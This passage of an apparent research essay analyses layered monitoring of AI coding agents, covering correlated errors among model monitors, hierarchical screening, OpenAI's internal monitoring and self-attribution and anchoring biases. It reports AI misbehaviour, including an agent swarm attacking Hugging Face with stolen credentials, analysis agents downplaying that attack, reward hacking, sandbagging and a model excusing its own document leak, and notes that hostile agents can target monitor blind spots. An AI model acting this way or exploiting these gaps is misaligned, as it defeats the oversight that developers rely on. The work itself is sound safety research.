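Kim and colleagues found a related bias. Their judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one. A monitor could therefore be lenient toward a coding agent that resembles it, even if the monitor is the only reviewer.

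Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Stronger models have since replaced those in both studies, so correlations may now be higher, though stronger models also make fewer mistakes.

### Monitors from different families

Martin and Mercer suggest using monitors from different developers as a remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much this helps. They gave true and false claims from five datasets to 15 models in five families, including Llama and Qwen, and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. This is the joint miss rate, with false claims in place of harmful commands.

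For the comparison between families, Gorbett and colleagues did not rely on the models' written answers. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true claims from false ones using a model's internal activity. They tried two kinds:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Both accept a false claim, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
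| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Both accept a false claim, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing model families lowered the error correlation ρ with both probes, but barely changed how often two models accepted the same false claim. About half of the shared errors came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends only on how accurate the models are. A modest drop in ρ reduces the other half a little, and a less accurate partner can cancel that reduction.

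The choice of models accounted for part of the result. Two of the five families contained only one model each, both less accurate than average, which worsened the results for mixed pairs. Without those two families, mixing reduced shared errors by about one percentage point with the mass-mean probe and not at all with the logistic probe.

In the worked case, where two reviewers each miss 20%, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the joint miss rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. A miss rate of 26% instead of 20% for the reviewer from the new family cancels this gain and returns the joint miss rate to 9.8%.

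Individual pairs of models differed far more than families did. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim ranged from 0.5% to 29%, depending on the pair and the dataset. A developer choosing a second monitor would therefore learn more from testing candidate pairs on realistic cases than from checking who made the models.

Better accuracy reduced shared errors more than diversity did. When Gorbett and colleagues replaced the models' written verdicts with mass-mean probes that accepted claims at the same rate, shared errors fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from p₁p₂, the rate of shared errors expected if the models erred independently, which fell from 9.3% to 5.4%. The correlation term barely changed.

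Measuring shared errors normally requires knowing the right answers, which a developer often doesn't. Gorbett and colleagues therefore also asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two models each accept both claims, a developer can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is false. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it can't distinguish two models that accept only the false claim from two that accept only the true one.

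All of this concerns fixed claims, most of them factual. Gorbett and colleagues caution that errors may be more correlated when models judge another model's work, as monitors do.

### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which Gorbett and colleagues cite, tested a whole panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer.

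The average error correlation between judges was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an effective number of votes with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the average of the n correlated votes. Nine judges whose votes have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.39 provide about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Five judges provide almost 2 votes' worth, and no number of judges could provide more than 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

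The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. If the judges had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The three most correlated pairs all came from different model families. Weighting the judges by accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

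The test was hard because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so a "wrong" verdict sometimes meant siding with a sizeable human minority. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Model family also mattered more in *SynthAVE* than in Kohli's study. The error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The benefit of diversity evidently depends on the task, and neither study tested judges on harmful commands.

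The correlation between reviewers' errors on ordinary cases may also understate the problem in a control experiment, because a hostile agent can look for cases that every reviewer misses.

### Shirking

Psychologists call it social loafing when people make less effort on a shared task than they would alone. Sagan argued that even elite guards might do this, and Bunn showed how much depends on the amount. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every guard added. Treating the guards as reviewers under an any-flag rule who otherwise err independently, these assumptions give the following shares of harmful commands caught:

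| Reviewers | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds multiplication more plausible, because many facilities employ large guard forces and their managers evidently don't think a handful of guards is enough to make everyone useless. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking alone wasted effort but did not make security backfire. With the settings used, about 17 guards did the work of ten attentive ones. Shirking did worsen common-mode error, because managers hired more guards to compensate, which increased the risk of infiltration.

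Experiments with human inspectors show that the effect exists but varies. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and half checked boards that a robot had apparently inspected and marked first. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but it then missed five defects. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

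Both groups searched for about the same time and examined nearly all of each board, so the people working after the robot seem to have looked without paying full attention. An architecture that logs only whether a reviewer opened a case, or for how long, would not detect this. The second check was still useful. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and the people checking after it missed fewer than two of those five. If they had been as accurate as people working alone, they would have missed fewer than one.

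*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which pairs of people inspected the same images one after the other. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector shirked, even though both knew they were part of a team. When the marks were visible, the second inspector spent less time searching. In both experiments, the pairs together still found more targets than individuals did.

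Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found less benefit from having people work side by side. In simulated chemical plants, people checked an automated system's decisions less often when a partner was also responsible. In one of these experiments, two people together checked no more decisions than one person alone. Two aviation studies found that pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals. In another experiment, people proofreading a document after someone else missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable, but not if that reader had been less reliable. A reliable monitor may therefore make the engineer who checks after it less careful.

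There is little comparable evidence on AI reviewers. *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act* (2026) found that three AI verifiers each blocked somewhat less often in a chain than alone. The largest drop was from 41% to 30%, but none of the differences was statistically significant. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studies "cognitive loafing" in language models on reasoning tasks, not review.

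An AI monitor does not get bored or resent doing a colleague's work, so the human results may not carry over. Its verdict can still depend on its instructions, including any mention of a later check. A developer can test for this by having the same monitor review the same commands with and without that mention, and can remove the mention if it changes the verdicts. It is harder to keep human reviewers unaware of a later check, because they usually know how the organization works.

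Bunn proposed measuring the effect of the number of guards in the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. But guards know when an exercise is taking place and are unlikely to shirk then. Tests of human reviewers in an AI control experiment could underestimate shirking for the same reason.

### Overcompensation

Overcompensation happens outside the group of reviewers. For example, a developer who adds a second monitor might conclude that the coding agent is now safer and let it work on more sensitive systems or with fewer human approvals. This can add enough risk to cancel the protection the second monitor provides.

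Giving an agent more risky work after adding a reviewer is not necessarily a mistake, because developers want safeguards partly so that they can use a capable model for more work. It becomes a mistake if they overestimate the protection. Suppose a developer assumes that a second reviewer will cut misses from 20% to 4%, and therefore lets the agent run five times as many risky commands. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the miss rate is 8.8%, and 2.2 times as many harmful commands get through as with one reviewer and the original workload.

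Advocates of N-version programming reasoned similarly. Knight and Leveson report arguments that voting among versions would allow each version to be less reliable, and even a suggestion to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. Both proposed savings depended on the versions failing independently, an assumption that Knight and Leveson's experiment rejected.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers opened more risky facilities when security seemed good and cut back when it seemed poor. Overcompensation on its own did not make security backfire, so the simulation supported only two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But the number of facilities kept growing until the guards had little margin left, and infiltration could then easily make the system fail. In longer runs, security eventually fell however weak the attackers were at the start, and their strength affected only how soon this happened.

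A control experiment with a fixed set of tasks would not detect overcompensation, because overcompensation begins only after the developer has seen the experiment's result and decided what else to let the agent do.

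## Hierarchical review: screening first, escalating later

If a second review of every action adds little, a developer can instead pay for a better reviewer and use it on only a few actions. A hierarchy does this in four steps. A cheap screen, usually a small model, reads every action and gives it a suspicion score. Actions that score below an escalation threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a costly reviewer, such as a larger model with more time to investigate. Cases that this reviewer confirms go to a final authority, often a person, who decides what happens to the action and to the agent. (This is escalation, not the successive approvals of Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy.)

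The costly reviewer sees only the actions the screen flags, so it can correct the screen's false alarms but not its misses. If the screen flags a share s of the harmful actions and the costly reviewer confirms a share r of those, the hierarchy stops a share s × r of all harmful actions, which cannot exceed s even if the costly reviewer is perfect.

### One million actions

Suppose a coding agent takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The screen flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the rest. Of the actions it receives, the costly reviewer judges 90% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones to be harmful.

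| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 |
| Screen lets through | 10 | 979,902 |
| Screen escalates | 90 | 19,998 |
| Costly reviewer releases | 9 | 18,998 |
| Costly reviewer confirms | 81 | 1,000 |

The whole hierarchy has a miss rate of 19% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The costly reviewer reads 20,088 cases, about 2% of the traffic. If each of its reviews costs 50 times as much as one by the screen, the hierarchy costs about 4% as much as having the costly reviewer read everything.

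The costly reviewer has a harder task than the screen because the only harmless cases it receives are those that already looked suspicious, so its 5% false-alarm rate is not directly comparable to the screen's 2%. If a developer tested the reviewer on ordinary traffic, it would probably raise fewer false alarms, and the developer would then underestimate how many harmless actions the hierarchy stops.

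Harmful actions make up one in 10,000 of all actions, one in 223 of the cases escalated to the costly reviewer, and one in 13 of the cases it confirms. Most cases that reach the final authority are therefore still false alarms. At two minutes per case, an engineer would need 36 hours to review the 1,081 confirmed cases and 670 hours to review all 20,088 escalated cases.

The costly reviewer's nine misses are much easier to find afterwards than the screen's ten. The reviewer's misses are among 19,007 released cases, so an auditor who rereads 1,000 of those at random has a 38% chance of finding at least one. The screen's misses are among nearly 980,000 actions, and rereading 1,000 of those at random gives only a 1% chance. Auditing ordinary traffic is therefore a poor way to measure the screen's miss rate, even though the system can't catch harmful actions that the screen misses. A developer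 can instead plant known harmful actions and count how many the screen catches.

### Moving the threshold

The developer can lower the threshold so the screen misses less. Suppose the screen's scores again follow two bell curves of equal width, now about 3.3 standard deviations apart, which gives the 90% and 2% above. If the costly reviewer's rates stay the same, the results are as follows.

| Harmless actions the screen flags | Cases escalated | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
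|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,077 | 70 | 250 |
| 1% | 10,083 | 76 | 500 |
| 2% | 20,088 | 81 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 50,090 | 86 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 100,088 | 88 | 5,000 |

Going from 0.5% to 1% takes about 830 extra reviews for each additional harmful action stopped. Going from 5% to 10% takes about 22,000.

The threshold also determines which stage is worth improving. At 0.5%, the screen misses 22 harmful actions and the second-stage reviewer misses 8. At 10%, the screen misses only 2 and the second-stage reviewer misses 10, so a better screen would hardly help.

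In practice, the costly reviewer's error rates would change with the escalation threshold. A lower threshold also escalates cases that look less suspicious. These are easier to release, so the reviewer would wrongly flag a smaller share of the harmless cases but miss a larger share of the harmful ones.

### When the costly reviewer runs out of time

If the screen escalates 20,088 cases but the costly reviewer has time for only 10,000, the outcome depends on how the developer manages the queue.

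| Rule for the queue | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Read in order of arrival, let the rest go ahead | 40 | 500 |
| Read in order of arrival, block the rest | 86 | 10,500 |
| Read the highest scores first, let the rest go ahead | 76 | 500 |
| Skim every case, confirming 70% of harmful ones instead of 90% | 63 | 1,000 |

Sorting the queue by score nearly doubles the number of harmful actions stopped, from 40 to 76, with no extra reviewing. It has the same effect as raising the threshold until the reviewer can keep up. Sorting requires the screen to pass on its scores, not just a flag.

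Skimming does better than sorting only if the hurried reviewer still confirms more than 84% of the harmful cases. A human reviewer may not manage that. In Anthropic's coding study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already handled. Blocking every unread case stops the largest number of harmful actions, but it also stops about 1% of the agent's harmless work.

### AI triage in breast-cancer screening

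Most organized breast-screening programmes in Europe have two radiologists read every mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains that if either radiologist sees something suspicious, a consensus or arbitration process usually decides the outcome. Double reading is expensive, and radiologists are scarce.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a hierarchy that uses fewer readings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored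 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

One radiologist, instead of two, read each scan with a low score. Because that radiologist could still find a cancer the software had missed, the software's misses did not limit how many cancers the whole system could detect.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a 45% saving. The measured saving was 44.2%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis that covers all three published analyses of the trial.

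| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The ratio between the two groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), and the trial's highest acceptable value was 1.20. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported reading did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but not that it reduced them. The difference in miss rates was statistically significant.

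Because the false-alarm rates were equal, greater caution cannot explain the lower miss rate. Extra human effort cannot explain it either, because the hierarchy used fewer human readings. But the software both decided how many radiologists read each scan and helped them read it, so the results cannot separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of the help.

Sánchez notes that no analysis of the trial measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Some of the additional cancers could be overdiagnosed. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thought a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

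ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, used AI in parallel, as one of two readers of every scan. One radiologist and the AI together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. MASAI's 29% increase in detection is much larger, but the studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that triage is better.

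Cancer screening programmes can count their misses because most missed cancers that matter eventually cause symptoms. Harmful actions by AI agents produce no comparable signal, so if a monitor misses a command that quietly leaks data, the developer may never find out.

### A hierarchy made entirely of AI agents

*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a hierarchy of AI agents to make AI answers to medical questions safer. The agents play roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, in three tiers. One agent chooses which roles a case needs, and another assigns those roles to tiers and decides where the case starts. Each reviewing agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning, and whether it recommends escalation.

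Escalation follows an any-flag rule, so a case can move up if any agent in a tier recommends it or if the tier agrees on it after discussion. The higher tier may refuse the case and return it with feedback, which limits its workload but creates another point at which a dangerous case can stop moving up. A separate agent, not the top tier, gives the final answer after reading all the opinions and discussion summaries.

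The system can also request a human decision. The agents often requested one when they were highly confident, mainly in cases they rated as high or critical risk. A rule that escalated only uncertain cases would not have sent these cases to a person.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues compared the system with single models and other teams of agents, and report that it scored highest on four of five tests. On a test of medical triage, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the best alternative. Other gains were too small to mean much. On a multiple-choice test of health knowledge, it scored 92.0% against 91.3%, each plus or minus about two points.

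The ablations, which remove or change one part of the system at a time, are more useful for the question of architecture. Removing the first tier's agents reduced safety most, and removing the third tier reduced it least. This fits the argument that the first stage limits the rest. However, the first tier had three agents and the third had one, so part of the difference may reflect how many agents were removed.

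The next ablation put every agent in the same tier. The full hierarchy scored over 3.2% better than these single-tier versions, and the version in which every agent had a third-tier role did worst. But the hierarchy was only slightly better than one model that played all the roles in turn, so at least on that test, most of the benefit did not require separate reviewers. The gap was larger on the triage test, 62.0% against 55.1%.

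Kim, Jeong and colleagues also varied where they placed the strongest models. Putting them in the first tier and weaker ones in the higher tiers was nearly as safe as using the strongest model in every tier. The reverse order, which resembles a cheap screen backed by an expert, was less safe.

That result does not settle how to build a monitor for a coding agent. A strong first tier is affordable in a medical system that gives each question to several agents, but in the example of a million actions, a screen that cost as much as the expensive reviewer would multiply the total cost by about 25. The tests also graded the quality of answers, and the ablations did not hold false alarms equal, so a better safety score could partly reflect a more cautious system.

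In a further test, the researchers instructed some of the reviewing agents to play down risks and resist escalation. Safety fell as the share of these agents grew, but it stayed higher than in two other multi-agent systems. The test did not cover cases where the agent under review is hostile.

### OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI uses hierarchical review to monitor the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes how the system worked in March 2026. After an agent finished a session, a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking read the whole record, including the agent's private reasoning, its commands and their results. Within 30 minutes, it assigned the session a category and a severity level. Suspicious cases went to people on OpenAI's safety and security teams.

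The monitor read tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 triggered a moderate-severity alert, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

That is about seven moderate alerts a day, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions, which a small team can investigate properly. The costly reviewer in the worked example confirms about 11 cases per 10,000 actions, but the two rates are not directly comparable because a session contains many actions. Few alerts can mean that the monitor is accurate, that it is lenient, or that there is little to find. Only the miss rate would distinguish these explanations, and OpenAI said it could not yet measure that rate with confidence on real traffic.

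Employee reports provided one partial check on the monitor, which had flagged every incident that employees reported separately. This is encouraging because the reports came from outside the hierarchy and could have exposed incidents it missed. But employees probably notice the more conspicuous incidents, which are also the easiest for a monitor to find, so the check is weaker evidence about how the monitor would handle a subtle attack.

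OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from unusual or local setups, never reached the monitor. In 20 million sessions, 0.1% would be 20,000. No later stage reviews these sessions, just as none reviews cases that a screen passes by mistake.

Review also took place only after sessions ended, so people could investigate and repair damage but could not stop a harmful command. OpenAI said that faster reviews might eventually make it possible to check actions before they took effect.

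In August 2026, when OpenAI had paused some of its training of new models, Constantin (2026) reported on the company's new monitoring in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. By late October, OpenAI's review hierarchy had more levels. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. It also lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, along with audits of current traffic, all of which could help estimate a miss rate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, includes both monitoring and safeguards that block actions.

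### A person who depends on AI summaries

When there are several automated layers below the human reviewer, that person may read only an AI model's summary of what happened. The summary works like another screen, because the person cannot act on a fact it leaves out. In the worked example, if one in ten summaries of harmful cases made the case look innocent, the person would stop about 73 harmful actions instead of 81, even with perfect judgment.

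In 2026, the evaluation organization METR examined the records of a swarm of AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The records included more than a thousand extremely long transcripts, and METR (2026) says it had to delegate much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". The analysis cost about $400,000 in model use, or some $300 per transcript.

Semafor reports that some of these analysis agents adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were investigating. One did not clearly identify an attacker's use of stolen credentials as malicious. A second then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was an unauthorized message board where the attacking agents were planning together. The second review made the account more lenient, so someone who read only the final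 version would have been worse informed than someone who read the first.

Human experts do not reliably correct such mistakes. Sánchez cites studies in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Those studies were small or not randomized, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well AI models can read agents' records. They used transcripts that METR's human reviewers had already labelled and asked five models to find the misbehaviour. With false alarms on 5% of the harmless transcripts, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats on the scoring of its task. They caught about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. (Researchers had produced most of the sandbagging by instructing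 models to do it, so spontaneous cases might look different.)

Catching more cases meant more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when an overseer must catch nearly every case, but very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

The first conclusion is even stronger when harm is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it reads a million transcripts, of which 100 record harmful behaviour, it flags 80 of those and about 50,000 harmless ones. The person at the top then needs another AI model to sort the flags, and depends on that model's judgment as well.

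The second conclusion holds only if misbehaviour is fairly common. An overseer can estimate its frequency by correcting the share of transcripts flagged for the model's known errors:

frequency = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose a screening model flags 80% of harmful transcripts and 5% of harmless ones. If it flags 8% of all transcripts, the estimated share that are harmful is (8 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 4%. But if only one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, the model flags 5.0075% of them all. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1%, the extra false alarms would outnumber the flags on harmful transcripts by more than ten to one.

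## What reviewers see of the work and of each other's verdicts

The person at the top of a hierarchy may see too little of a case to judge it. In an architecture with shared context, a reviewer may instead see too much, either by working in the conversation where the agent did its task or by reading an earlier reviewer's verdict before giving one.

A reviewer inside the agent's conversation has access to the task, the files and every earlier step. It also needs little extra compute, because the computer has already processed the text. But it is less independent of the work, especially if the same model did the work. A reviewer who reads an earlier verdict gains another opinion, perhaps from a better judge, but becomes less likely to correct that opinion if it is wrong.

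### Models that review their own work

The simplest way to add a reviewer to a coding agent is to ask the agent whether the code it just wrote is safe. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested how much the answer depends on where the question comes in the conversation. They had ten models rate actions such as code changes and emails in three formats. In the baseline format, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and the rating in one reply.

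Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias. It appeared in every model they studied, though not on every task.

For code, they could check the ratings by running each project's tests. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working code from faulty code. It is the probability that a randomly chosen piece of working code gets a better rating than a randomly chosen piece of faulty code. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

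When GPT-5 rated its own code, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If the ratings followed the bell curves used in the earlier examples, a monitor that flagged 5% of working code would miss about 5% of faulty code at an AUROC of 0.99, 37% at 0.92 and 46% at 0.89.

The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of faulty code more than its ratings of working code, which moving the threshold cannot correct. If GPT-5 had instead added two points to every rating, the order of the ratings, and therefore the AUROC, would have stayed the same, and a developer could have corrected for the leniency by moving the threshold.

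In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure code in a fresh conversation and attributed it to the model itself, attributed it to another model, or gave no source. The average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. These labels were only claims in the user's message, whereas in the formats that produced the bias, the model had actually generated the code and then rated it in the same conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that the earlier output acts as a commitment, and that a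 model trained to behave coherently stays consistent with it when rating the code, but they have not established this mechanism.

The bias is therefore easy to miss in testing. Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples written by people or by other models. The monitor did not generate these examples, so the bias is usually much weaker, even if developers insert them into the conversation as the monitor's own earlier messages. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the previous-turn and same-turn formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on such a test would overestimate how well a model reviews its own work and would probably set the wrong threshold.

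The remedy is to copy the record and the proposed action into a fresh conversation. The reviewer then has the same information, and the only drawback is that the computer must process the text again. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and the size of the bias in sessions lasting hours is unknown.

In a control experiment, no developer would rely on an untrusted model to review itself. But a trusted model can also end up reviewing its own work if it rewrites a suspicious command and then has to approve the new version.

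### Knowing who did the work

A reviewer in a fresh conversation may still learn who did the work. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two AI models review 165 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models saw each paper with no authors listed, with authors from highly ranked universities, and with authors from invented, obscure-sounding institutions. One model's average scores were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 out of 10, and the other's varied just as little. The authors' identity also made no difference to how many planted errors the models found.

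This is weaker evidence of impartiality than it seems, because the models hardly distinguished between papers. Their average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of papers, including those the conference had rejected, while human averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. The models also found only 12.1% of the 145 planted errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's claims, so a famous name could not have made them much less careful.

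Results have differed with other models and tasks. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which models' agreement with the same text dropped from 95% to 15% when its stated source changed. Leaving out the name of the model or engineer that proposed a command is an easy precaution, unless the monitor needs that information.

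### How a chain of verdicts settles too early

Seeing earlier verdicts can lead a group of reviewers to wrong verdicts even if every reviewer reasons perfectly. Suppose half of all commands are harmful, and missing a harmful command is as bad as flagging a harmless one. Each reviewer has private evidence that points to the correct verdict 70% of the time, independently of the others. The reviewers work in turn, and each sees all the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

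The first reviewer follows their own evidence. If the second reviewer's evidence contradicts the first verdict, the two balance exactly, and we can assume that the second reviewer also follows their own evidence. If the first two verdicts match, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1. Contrary evidence would only reduce those odds to 2.3 to 1, so the third reviewer does best to agree with the first two regardless of their own evidence. The third verdict therefore adds no information, and every later reviewer is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

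The first two reviewers are both right with probability 0.7² = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two reviewers start afresh. The chain therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%.

If fifteen reviewers judged the command without seeing one another's verdicts, their majority vote would be wrong 5.0% of the time. The chain does worse because it uses the evidence of only 3.4 reviewers on average before the cascade starts. No matter how long the chain gets, it is only slightly more accurate than a majority vote of five independent reviewers, which is wrong 16.3% of the time.

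Each reviewer still has good reason to follow the others. A reviewer who joins a cascade is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70% for one who relies on private evidence. A developer who scored reviewers individually would therefore rank the imitators highest. Seeing one another's verdicts also makes unanimity weaker evidence. If fifteen reviewers all called a command harmless, the odds that they were right would be about 330,000 to 1 if they had judged independently, but only 5.4 to 1 if they had seen one another's verdicts.

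Papastavrou and Athans analysed a chain in which each reviewer saw only the latest verdict. Their formula gives an error of 24.7% for an endless chain when the evidence is right 70% of the time. Showing reviewers every verdict is therefore better than showing them only the last one.

### Cascades among people and among models

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with a guessing game. The experimenters chose one of two urns without telling participants which. Each participant privately saw a draw from that urn, then publicly guessed which urn it was, and was paid for a correct guess. If the early guesses agreed, it was rational for later participants to repeat them whatever their own draw showed. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where earlier guesses gave one urn a clear enough lead.

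In a further experiment, Huck and Oechssler (1999, *Informational cascades in the laboratory*) tested whether people join cascades by reasoning in this way and found little support for that explanation. The rule "follow your own signal" fit their data much better. Reviewers who follow this rule are less accurate individually, but they help the group because their verdicts continue to give later reviewers new information.

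AI models may be more easily swayed by other reviewers' verdicts. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, describes models that judged applications in sequence. Large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, so the first decision almost always passed down the chain unchanged. High agreement does not prove imitation, since models with similar training might have agreed anyway. Measuring imitation would require comparing these verdicts with those the same models give when they cannot see the earlier ones.

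Kapetanovic and colleagues made that comparison. One of their experiments used marketing messages that people had labelled as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. GPT-4.1 reviewed the 222 messages that an older AI classifier had mislabelled.

| | Earlier label hidden | Earlier label shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 corrected the mistake | 21.6% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 repeated the same wrong label | 65.8% | 81.5% |

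GPT-4.1 repeated about two-thirds of the mistakes even with the earlier label hidden, so the two models already shared many errors. Showing it the label roughly halved the number of corrections, which are the reason for having a second reviewer.

In a second test, Kapetanovic and colleagues took messages that the classifier had labelled correctly and gave each a wrong label. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 10.2% of the verdicts it had got right without a label changed to match the wrong one.

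They also had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with or without a note giving an earlier score. The earlier scores were random, but always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when they saw the note, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. The average drop was smallest for code review, at 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other kinds of text. This is mildly reassuring about a coding agent's monitors, but there were only five code-review tasks. The note also described the text as a revision and included the number of attempts, so the earlier score may not account for the whole effect.

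Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier verdict removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages, but on the one scoring task where the researchers tried it, the drop was as large as without the instruction. A developer who wants independent verdicts should therefore remove earlier ones from the monitor's input.

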